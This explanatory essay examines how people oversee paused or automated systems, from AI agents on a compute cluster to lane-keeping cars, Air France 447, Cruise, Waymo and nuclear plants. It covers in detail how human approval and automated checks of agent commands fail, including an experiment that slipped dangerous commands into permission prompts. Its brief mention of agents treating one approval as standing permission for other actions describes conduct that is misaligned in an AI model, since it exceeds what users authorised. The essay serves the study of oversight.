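An agent can save its own state during a pause, but other things may change before it resumes. Suppose the user approves the deletion of the job train-v2 in the evening, and the agent resumes the next morning. Overnight, the job finished and a colleague started another one with the same name. The command the user approved would now destroy the colleague's work. This kind of fault is known in computer security as "time of check to time of use". A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts on the old result.

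Under MCP's rules, saved state should name the user it belongs to, expire after a short time, and include a fingerprint of the original request, so that the tool can reject it if someone attaches it to a different request. The state can still be used a second time before it expires, so a tool that must act only once has to enforce that itself. The fingerprint also doesn't help with the reused job name, because "Delete train-v2" has the same fingerprint in the morning as it did the evening before, even though the name refers to a different job by then.

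A2A is less specific. According to AGNTCY, the protocol's working draft doesn't define how much an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. Under the draft, entering the "authorisation required" state doesn't itself authorise anything. An agent also can't assume that a permission obtained in that state covers later messages on the same task, unless the agent's developer, the issuer of the permission or an extension to the protocol specifies that it does.

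An expiry time is a crude remedy. If there is a 2% chance each hour that something relevant changes, the chance is 15% after eight hours and 38% after a day. A one-hour limit would hold the risk to 2%, but the operator would often have to approve again when nothing had changed, and repeated requests cause approval fatigue. A better approach is for the system to record the facts the approval was based on and check them again when it resumes. On the cluster, these would be the job's unique number, owner and status. If they all match, the agent goes ahead; otherwise, it tells the operator what changed and asks again.

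Even this leaves a gap between the check and the deletion. If the tool allows it, the agent can close the gap by putting the condition in the command, such as "delete job 4812 only if it still belongs to this user", so that the tool checks and deletes in one step.

### A car that hands over control

In a moving car, the safe state is harder to reach and the wait is much shorter. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The system does the driving while it is active, and it must recognise when it is about to reach its limits and return the task to the driver.

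The hand-off begins with a transition demand, the system's request that the driver take over. It may be triggered by a planned event, such as a motorway exit, or an unplanned one, such as road works, bad weather or missing lane markings. The system keeps driving, but as soon as the demand starts, the car must shut off whatever else the driver was doing on its built-in screens. The system must intensify the warning within four seconds, and if the driver doesn't respond, it performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. For a planned event, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching the event.

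In the ten seconds after a takeover request, a car at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², the regulation's normal maximum target for this manoeuvre, it needs about another 160 metres to stop, which brings the total to more than half a kilometre. At 60 km/h, the total is about 200 metres. The car may slow down earlier, but the system still has to deal with whatever is on that stretch of road.

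For this reason, the regulation requires the system to brake or swerve by itself in an emergency, when a collision is so close that braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent it. Hand-offs are for situations in which the system can still drive safely for a while.

Stopping in a live motorway lane is dangerous, and the original version of the regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h. The current version permits higher speeds only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. Once the car has stopped, it can't move off again until the driver acts. The technical rules don't settle who is legally responsible for a crash during these ten seconds.

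A car without a driver has nobody to alert, so the fallback has to handle every case in which the system can't go on. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for such systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Under a notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the countries in the underlying treaty have six months to respond to the draft regulation on automated driving, which takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object.

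### How long drivers take

*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers took to respond when automation reached its limits. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds, with a mean of 2.7 seconds.

Drivers took longer to take over when they were holding a phone or tablet, when they were doing something that took their eyes off the road, and when the warning was only visual or absent. They were faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, so laboratory times are shorter than a first takeover on a real road would be. Age had no consistent effect. Times varied more between drivers in conditions with longer averages, so a slow average means that some drivers are very slow.

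Urgency also shortened the times, so the 2.7-second average is easy to misread. Many experiments put an obstacle a few seconds ahead, so drivers had to respond within that time. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator and let them take over at their own pace. Half of those who had been reading needed more than six seconds, and the slowest takeovers lasted over 20. A system that hands over after three seconds because the average is 2.7 would do so before many drivers were ready. Even the regulation's ten seconds would be too short for the slowest drivers, and the car would already be braking when they took over.

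A fast response may also be a poor one. In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?*, Gold and colleagues (2013) alerted drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds decided sooner but generally drove worse. Takeover time is usually measured up to the moment the driver first steers or brakes, and by then the driver may not have understood the situation or even checked the mirrors.

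### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. This account follows the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority.

The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet at night, near storm clouds. The captain had left for a rest period a few minutes earlier, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and their readings began to disagree. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended, because it no longer had a reliable airspeed reading. The automatic thrust control disconnected too, and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against a stall, the loss of lift when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

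The pilot flying announced within about a second that he had the controls, an excellent takeover by the measure used in driving studies. But he then pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet and lost speed. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, a continuous stall warning began and lasted 54 seconds. He kept pulling back for most of that time. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

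The original fault made the left-hand display show the wrong speed for 29 seconds, and the right-hand one for at most 61. The crew had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, which is essentially to set a known nose angle and engine power and hold them. They noticed that the speed readings were gone but never called for the procedure. The BEA found that the failure had completely surprised them, and that neither co-pilot had trained at high altitude for this failure or for manual flying.

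The system also gave the crew little of the information it had. Its computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the central display had no message that made this clear. The crew saw messages about the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and had to work out the cause themselves. Later the stall warning became misleading. The computers treated speed readings below 60 knots as invalid and silenced the warning, so it stopped when the aircraft was deepest in the stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

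The autopilot had detected a real problem with the airspeed readings. The weakness was the fallback, which gave the crew full control at once, when it was hardest to understand what had happened. The aircraft was in steady level flight, so the system could have displayed a plain message that the airspeeds disagreed and switched to a reduced mode that held the nose angle and power for a minute. That would probably have covered the whole period of bad readings and given the crew time to find the procedure before they had to fly. Such a mode would need its own safeguards, because holding the controls steady is wrong in some other failures.

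### The Cruise collision

A driverless taxi's fallback harmed a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver struck her and threw her into the path of the taxi, which was operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise's designers intended pulling over to bring the car to a safe state, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash. According to Cruise's recall report, filed with the US road safety regulator in November 2023, the software was supposed to pull over or stay put depending on the type of collision. It classified this one as a side impact, for which it was programmed to leave the lane. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that a side camera showed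 the pedestrian's legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but never classified them as a person or tracked them.

The taxi had detected a collision but had not located the pedestrian, and it acted as if the situation were settled. A person would have had good reason to get out and look before moving the car. The software had no such step, and no pause trigger applied to the fallback. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar crash.

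Staying still isn't always safe either. A car may have stopped on a railway crossing, or its battery may be on fire. But after a collision, moving can do irreversible harm, while standing still with the hazard lights on usually gives a remote operator time to look through the cameras. A car that can't locate the person it has just hit should move only with positive evidence that the space around and beneath it is clear.

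### Thirty minutes in a nuclear plant

Nuclear engineers start with how long people need to respond, then design the plant to stay safe for that long without them. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety glossary defines a grace period as the time after an event during which a plant maintains a safety function without any action by staff, and gives a typical range of 20 minutes to 12 hours. Britain's nuclear regulator expects a plant to need no human intervention for about 30 minutes after a fault requires protective action.

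During that half hour, automatic systems shut down the reactor, start the emergency pumps and remove the heat the fuel still gives off. The operators use the time to find out what has happened. Dozens of alarms may sound in the first minutes, many of them caused by one fault, and a hurried diagnosis is likely to be wrong. Some newer designs extend the period by relying on gravity and natural circulation instead of pumps. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor can cool itself for 72 hours without operators or outside power.

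Operators can still intervene during a grace period, even though they don't have to. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the emergency cooling pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. The operators misread the water level, and within about three minutes they had shut down one pump and reduced the flow from the other. Much of the core later melted. The plant would have suffered far less damage if they had left the pumps alone. A designer therefore also has to consider whether an operator should be able to switch off a protective system during the first minutes, and what evidence the operator must see first.

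The principle can be written as a condition for any hand-off:

**time the machine can keep things safe ≥ time for the person to notice, understand, decide and act**

The estimate of how long a person takes to respond has to cover slow responses as well as typical ones. Suppose that half of an agent's questions get an answer within five minutes and 90% within two hours, while the rest wait until the next morning. A ten-minute timeout would be long enough for little more than half of the questions. An operator with other cases already queued will take longer. An agent that can safely hold the work for 16 hours can wait for nearly all the answers. If it can hold for only ten minutes, the designer can find a second operator, have the agent ask before starting anything it can't safely interrupt, or keep it from doing that work when nobody is available.

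## How should a person resolve a paused case?

A person with enough time to respond can still make a bad decision. An approval prompt typically offers two buttons, approve and refuse. Neither fits a request like "cancel my job" when the user wants a job deleted but perhaps not the one the agent picked. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve people used an agent that asked for approval before irreversible actions, and four of them wanted a way to suggest an alternative.

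### Seven steps

A careful resolution has seven steps. On the cluster, where the operator is the agent's own user, they could go like this:

1. Confirm the current state. Both jobs are still running, and the agent has deleted nothing.
2. Identify the cause. Two names fit the request and the job list shows no owners, so the instruction is ambiguous and a fact is missing.
3. Get what is missing. The user meant train-v2b, which has been failing since lunch, and not train-v2, the agent's choice. The agent looks up the owner and finds that a colleague started train-v2b. The user therefore lacks the authority to cancel it and asks the colleague, who agrees but wants to keep the saved results.
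4. Choose an outcome. The user changes the action: stop train-v2b and keep its files.
5. Record the reason. The log names the user and the colleague, the facts they relied on, and the one job that the decision covers.
6. Recheck. Just before acting, the agent confirms that the job's number, owner and status haven't changed.
7. Resume, with permission for this action only.

In this case, answering one question raised another, so the user had to repeat the second and third steps. A user who started at the fourth step, with "Delete train-v2?" on the screen, would have judged the agent's guess without noticing the colleague's claim. For a trivial case such as renaming a scratch file, a quick answer is enough, because the whole procedure takes longer than fixing a mistake.

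### Who should answer

The person who happens to be available is often the wrong one to ask. Each cause of an indeterminate state calls for someone different.

| Cause | Who should settle it | Who might answer instead, and the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Whoever knows it or keeps the record | A manager, who may not know |
| Ambiguous instruction | Whoever gave the instruction | An experienced colleague, who can only guess |
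| Contradictory instructions | Someone with authority over both | Whoever spoke last, who may not be able to overrule the other |
| Task outside the system's competence | A specialist | The user, who may know less than the agent |
| Missing authority | Whoever holds it | Whoever knows most about the job |
| Conflict between values | A named decision-maker | A group in which nobody has the final say |

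*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from earlier research. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (for example, not being exhausted or drunk), and the motivation to do the job properly. In the paper's workshops, psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests, and one of their main needs was a clear understanding of their role and responsibilities. An automated system can help with this by stating in the hand-off whether the operator needs to supply a fact, give permission or make a choice.

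### When nobody can settle the case

If the right person can't be reached, or two people with equal authority disagree, the operator should record the case as unresolved. A later reader would take "approved" or "refused" as a decision. The operator should then do whatever keeps the most options open, such as suspending both jobs and copying their files, and should name someone to look at the case again at a set time.

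Sometimes every option destroys something. If the cluster can run either an urgent study or a colleague's three-day job, and waiting would ruin both, more information won't remove the conflict. The named decision-maker has to choose, and should record both what they chose and what they gave up.

Nuclear plants now have procedures for acting safely before anyone knows the cause of a problem. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing coolant. The water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, rose anyway, and the operators concluded that there was too much water. Emergency procedures at the time were organised by event, so a crew had to decide which accident it was facing before choosing instructions, and would follow the wrong ones if its diagnosis was wrong.

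After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had plants rewrite these procedures around symptoms. In the version for Westinghouse reactors, operators keep checking six safety functions in order of priority: the nuclear reaction has stopped, the core is cool, its heat has somewhere to go, the reactor vessel is not under dangerous stress, the containment building is sound, and the amount of coolant is right. They deal with the most serious problem first, and can restore cooling without knowing which pipe has broken. They may turn off the emergency pumps only when several readings agree, including the water level, a stable or rising pressure, and a temperature safely below boiling. At Three Mile Island the level was high but the pressure was falling, so operators following this rule would have kept the pumps running.

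Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, found that crews using symptom-based procedures in a simulator still had to work out what was happening, partly to recognise when the written steps didn't suit the situation. The procedures let them protect the reactor in the meantime. An operator of AI agents could use a similar list, first stopping any deletions, outgoing data and payments, and only then finding out what the agent was trying to do. Nobody appears to have tested such a list for agents.

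### What a hand-off should contain

The operator can follow the seven steps quickly only if the hand-off supplies most of what they need. It should have seven parts.

| Part | On the cluster |
|---|---|
| The question | Which job did you mean by "my job"? |
| The options | train-v2, train-v2b, neither, or something else |
| Evidence for and against each | train-v2 is the closest match by name; train-v2b has been failing since lunch; the list shows no owners |
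| What the agent has already done | It listed the jobs and changed nothing |
| What nobody can undo | Deleting a job loses its unsaved results |
| The deadline | 18:30, when another study needs the machine |
| The fallback | Both jobs keep running and the request lapses |

Hospitals have measured the effect of a structured hand-off. When doctors change shifts, the outgoing doctor passes on unfinished cases, and omissions can harm patients. I-PASS, a standard format for this conversation, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last part, the incoming doctor restates the main points and asks questions, which exposes misunderstandings while the outgoing doctor is still there.

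*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer and colleagues, 2014) compared 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospital programmes before and after they introduced I-PASS. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions (23%). Preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions (30%), while non-preventable harm hardly changed. Spoken hand-offs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

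The comparison has no control group from the same period, so other improvements in the hospitals may have contributed. Errors also fell significantly at only six of the nine sites. The programme included training, observation and feedback as well as the format, so a company that copies only the headings shouldn't expect the same result. But the receiver's synthesis would be easy to adopt for AI agents. Before resuming, the agent could display "Stop train-v2b, keep its files, leave train-v2 running" and wait for the user to confirm it. This would let the user notice if the agent has misunderstood, which an approve button does not.

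### How doubt disappears in a hand-off

A hand-off that contains only the agent's proposal doesn't show how close the agent came to proposing something else. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, use the term "confidence laundering" for what happens when an uncertain decision becomes a command or answer that shows no sign of the uncertainty, so whoever receives it trusts it too much.

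Their example is an agent choosing between three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is about 0.3 bits in the first case and 1.58 in the second, just below the maximum for three options. The agent picks the first query both times, so the next program receives identical input, with no sign of how uncertain the agent was. "Delete train-v2" would likewise look the same on the cluster whether the agent was nearly sure or almost guessing.

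Adding a confidence score restores only part of the lost information, because a single number can show how much doubt there is but not what kind. Shi and colleagues argue that a hand-off should convey both, because an ambiguous request needs clarification while weak evidence needs another search.

In an experiment by Shi and colleagues, a small language model used web search to answer each question 20 times. The researchers classed a question as uncertain if the meaning of the answers varied a lot. A second program then tried to identify the uncertain questions from what the first model passed on. It did best when it received some of the model's internal activity, and less well with the answer alone, a score or a written description of the uncertainty. People can't read internal activity, and the researchers recommend adding a readable summary where a person has to inspect the case. The experiment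 tested only hand-offs between programs, so it doesn't show which summary would help a person most.

### What people miss in an agent's log

Many agents show the operator a log of every step, which leaves out much less than a single proposal. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company, to test whether people could spot errors in such logs. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser and shows its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots.

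In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Among the attempts that finished, the person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant read and believed a log that listed three added items, but the basket contained two.

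The second study tested three shorter displays of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to evidence, and a specification listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. For the aquarium, one assumption would be that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked answer and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart made the process easy to follow but hid mistakes within the steps.

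For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full log and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. They compared this display with the original one on finished tasks, half of which had wrong answers.

| Measure | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all tasks | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when spotting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
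| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Going by the study's averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but they felt surer about them with the redesigned one. The redesign saved some time, and its small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the original display. With only twelve participants, all these differences are imprecise, and the gain in speed could be due to chance.

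The green ticks may be one reason for the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. In a hand-off, evidence from outside that account, such as the actual basket or the cluster's job list, is a better check. A list of assumptions is still useful because it contains choices the operator might not have known about. Participants in the second study used it to find errors.

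### Waymo's remote assistance

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has staff answer questions from its cars while the cars do the driving. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), staff don't watch the cars continuously. A car sends a question when it needs help, and it can use or reject the answer.

In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo describes how staff help its cars. A car sends a request in ambiguous situations even if it could confidently proceed. An answer takes seconds on average, and the car usually resolves the situation before one arrives. The questions range from whether the car is clean to how to get around an obstacle, and staff receive only the types they have passed a test on. The car checks any suggested path against current conditions, and in one example it waited because a cyclist was about to cross. Waymo logs every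 exchange. About 70 staff are on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, which can be too few when many cars send requests at once, as in a San Francisco power cut in December 2025.

This design follows much of the seven-step procedure, including a specific question, a matched operator, a log and a recheck, but it still failed in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus coming the other way. The bus was picking up children, with red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash,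 and five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies questioned claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. A car can reject a bad path because its sensors detect the cyclist whatever the staff member suggests. But the Austin car had requested help interpreting what its sensors detected, so it may have had little basis for overruling the answer. A recheck protects against a wrong answer only if it uses evidence that doesn't depend on that answer.

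The senator's office also asks whether a slow connection gave the staff member outdated information. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Waymo's typical one-way delay to its US centres is 0.15 seconds and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. The investigators may find that the cause was the image, the wording of the question, or inattention.

Whatever the cause, a wrong "no" could have killed a child, while a wrong "yes" would only have delayed an empty car. Waymo could require a second person to confirm any "no" in such cases. If each person wrongly answered "no" once in 100 cases and their mistakes were independent, both would do so once in 10,000, but two people looking at the same unclear image would make the same mistake more often than that. A safer rule would keep the car stopped until it has positive evidence that the bus is no longer signaling.

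### Turning answers into rules

If operators keep giving the same answer, the system can apply a rule instead of asking. On the cluster, the log might show that users nearly always mean a job they own. The rule could be "if exactly one matching job belongs to the user, choose it; otherwise ask". The recorded reasons are essential for writing such a rule. Operators might approve ten deletions, six because the user owned the job and four because a colleague consented, and only the six support this rule.

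A run of good outcomes is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If 30 similar approvals caused no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 10%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. After 300 harmless approvals, the limit is about 1%. After only one, it is 95%, so a single success is almost no evidence. These figures assume that someone would have noticed any harm and that future cases resemble past ones.

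However, one approval can turn into a standing permission. Anthropic's checking model sometimes treated the user's approval of one action as consent to a similar new one. In the example above, the colleague agreed to stop one failing job and keep its files. An agent that remembers this as "may stop colleagues' jobs" could later stop jobs that nobody agreed to stop. The broad user-written rules that Claude Code's auto mode suspends can have the same effect.

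A safe rule therefore specifies the action, what it applies to, the conditions and an expiry date. Someone with the relevant authority has to approve it. Repetition can justify a rule about facts or about what a user usually means, but a colleague's repeated agreement doesn't create authority.

A rule also needs checking after it takes effect, as Waymo's experience with school buses shows. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes a software defect that let cars that had stopped for a school bus start moving again before the bus withdrew its signals. Waymo reported that it had updated every affected car by mid-November 2025. The Austin incident happened two months later. In November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the regulator began examining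 whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents came after it.

The simplest way to check a rule is to keep sending a person a random sample of the cases it now handles. If the rule gets 2% of cases wrong, a person who carefully reviews 50 sampled cases has a 64% chance of finding at least one error. Reviewing 150 raises the chance to 95%.

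## Does the person's decision make the outcome better?

A person who decides a paused case improves the outcome only by catching something the machine would have got wrong. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often this happens. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study with Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode judged the same commands.

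The testers blocked 143 of the commands and the check blocked 937. The check allowed only 6 of the commands that the testers blocked. We can use these counts to work out what different rules would have stopped.

| What it takes to stop a command | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| The person objects | 143 (13.6%) |
| The automated check objects | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either one objects | 943 (89.6%) |
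| Both object | 137 (13.0%) |

Adding the person as a second barrier raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If 1 in 1,000 commands is dangerous, people would have to review about 175,000 commands to catch one more dangerous one. Letting users overrule every block would be much worse, because 800 of the 937 blocked commands would run if users judged as the testers did. Warning them that the automated check had blocked a command would probably make them more careful, but the experiment didn't test this.

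People also helped least with the commands that the check missed. They blocked only 5% of these 116 commands, compared with 15% of the commands that the check caught. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 instead of 6. The commands that the check missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's blocking rate stayed the same.

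### How much the experiment shows

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad command couldn't destroy anything they cared about. A programmer whose own files are at risk has more reason to read the prompt. But even if people were four times as vigilant on their own projects, they would catch 54% of the dangerous commands, far fewer than the check does.

More seriously, Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. A tester who refused everything would have scored 100%, so a catch rate alone can't measure judgement. The fall during sessions is also hard to interpret, because testers late in a session were more tired and had also seen more harmless prompts. Those who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

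Anthropic's data from ordinary use support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Users reject 3% of permission requests and 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The 3% doesn't by itself show carelessness, because nearly all commands are harmless. If 10 in 10,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject only 0.1% for being dangerous. The higher rejection rate for plans is more informative, because reviewing a plan means judging whether it is what the user wants, and the user knows that better than any automated check.

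Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The gap could also come from how many sessions were flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 63 seriously harmful sessions, all of them flagged, but the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the amount of serious harm was the same.

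Anthropic sells the product it tested and published these results to explain why auto mode would become the default. The experiment is still good evidence that people who approve commands one after another miss most of the dangerous ones, but it is weaker evidence of how large the difference is in real projects. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand.

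### Failing to see a problem and being unwilling to object

A person may approve a dangerous command because they don't recognise the danger, or because they suspect it but want stronger evidence before they refuse. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates these two causes.

Let H be the share of dangerous commands that a reviewer refuses and F the share of harmless commands that they refuse. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the reviewer tells the two kinds apart. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence they want before refusing. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

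**d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)**

**c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]**

Z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 16% becomes −1 and 2.3% becomes −2. Here are three imaginary reviewers.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless commands refused | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
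| Alert and willing to object | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Alert but reluctant to object | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Unable to tell the difference | 16% | 16% | 0 | 1 |

The reluctant reviewer is as good as the willing one at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. Making refusals easier, or assuring that reviewer that nobody will blame them for a delay, could help them catch a larger share of dangerous commands. The same measures would only make the reviewer with zero sensitivity refuse more commands of both kinds. That reviewer needs better information, more skill or more time.

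We can't place Anthropic's testers in this table without knowing how often they refused harmless commands. Suppose they refused 3%, the rate at which ordinary users reject permission requests. Their sensitivity would be about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5, so they would have both problems. With that sensitivity, they would have to refuse about two-thirds of harmless commands to match the check's 89%. Even if their actual refusal rate for harmless commands was only 1%, they would have to raise it to 50% to reach 89%. Telling people to be more suspicious would therefore not be enough.

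### Why people miss rare problems

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched simulated baggage. The miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one. Their criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners were not reliably less affected than novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower than 1.8, but the direction was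 consistent.

The shift was larger when people learned after each case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Approving an agent's commands may have a similar effect, because the user approves hundreds of commands in a row and nothing bad happens.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, that lapses of attention cause most of the misses. This is based on tests of 60 people, with targets in either 10% or 50% of the searches. The two explanations are hard to tell apart using averages. Suppose the alert and willing reviewer from the table has a wandering mind half the time and approves everything during those periods. They would then refuse 42% of the dangerous commands and 8% of the harmless ones. Their criterion would appear to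 rise from 0 to 0.8 and their sensitivity to fall from 2 to 1.2, although they apply the same standard as before whenever they are paying attention.

Attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have had limited success. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped people find more rare targets was inserting short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people received feedback. This also made them report more targets that weren't there. An approval system could insert harmless test commands that look dangerous, but its designers should expect more needless refusals.

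### How a recommendation changes the person's judgement

Unlike in a baggage search, the machine has already proposed an answer when a person sees an approval prompt. Automation bias can then affect the person's decision even if they think they are judging the case for themselves.

Benk and Miller tested this with 290 people who judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no help. Others saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, with or without extra material such as an explanation. One group received only tools for exploring the evidence.

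Overall accuracy was about the same in every group, but the people who saw recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence. This shift was largest (0.34) when an explanation came with the recommendation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same criterion as those with no help, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. A company that measured only accuracy would have missed that the recommendations changed which mistakes people made.

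People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. But their participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about professionals at work.

Another cause is that people lose situation awareness, which is their understanding of what a system is doing, what that implies and what is likely to happen next. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need for when they have to step in. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris linked higher levels of automation to lower situation awareness, which leaves people less able to take over when the automation fails.

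The same thing can happen in one afternoon with an AI agent. A programmer who writes every command knows which folder they are in and what they have just changed. If an agent has run 40 commands since the programmer last looked closely, the programmer may not know enough to see that the next one will delete the wrong folder.

### Checking the wrong thing

People can also check an agent's work and still miss the problem. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible test in two, and passed the tests despite a defect in two. The programmers were told in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

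The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 65 of the 71 cases they carried out at least one check beyond the passing tests, but many of these checks could not have exposed the defect.

In one task, the code was meant to add up a member's charges, and its silent defect was that it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 of the 71 cases, the programmer's targeted checks produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those 35, the programmer looked at the evidence and didn't realise what it meant.

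The programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. When they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so an approval system that asked "Are you sure?" would have stopped few of these mistakes.

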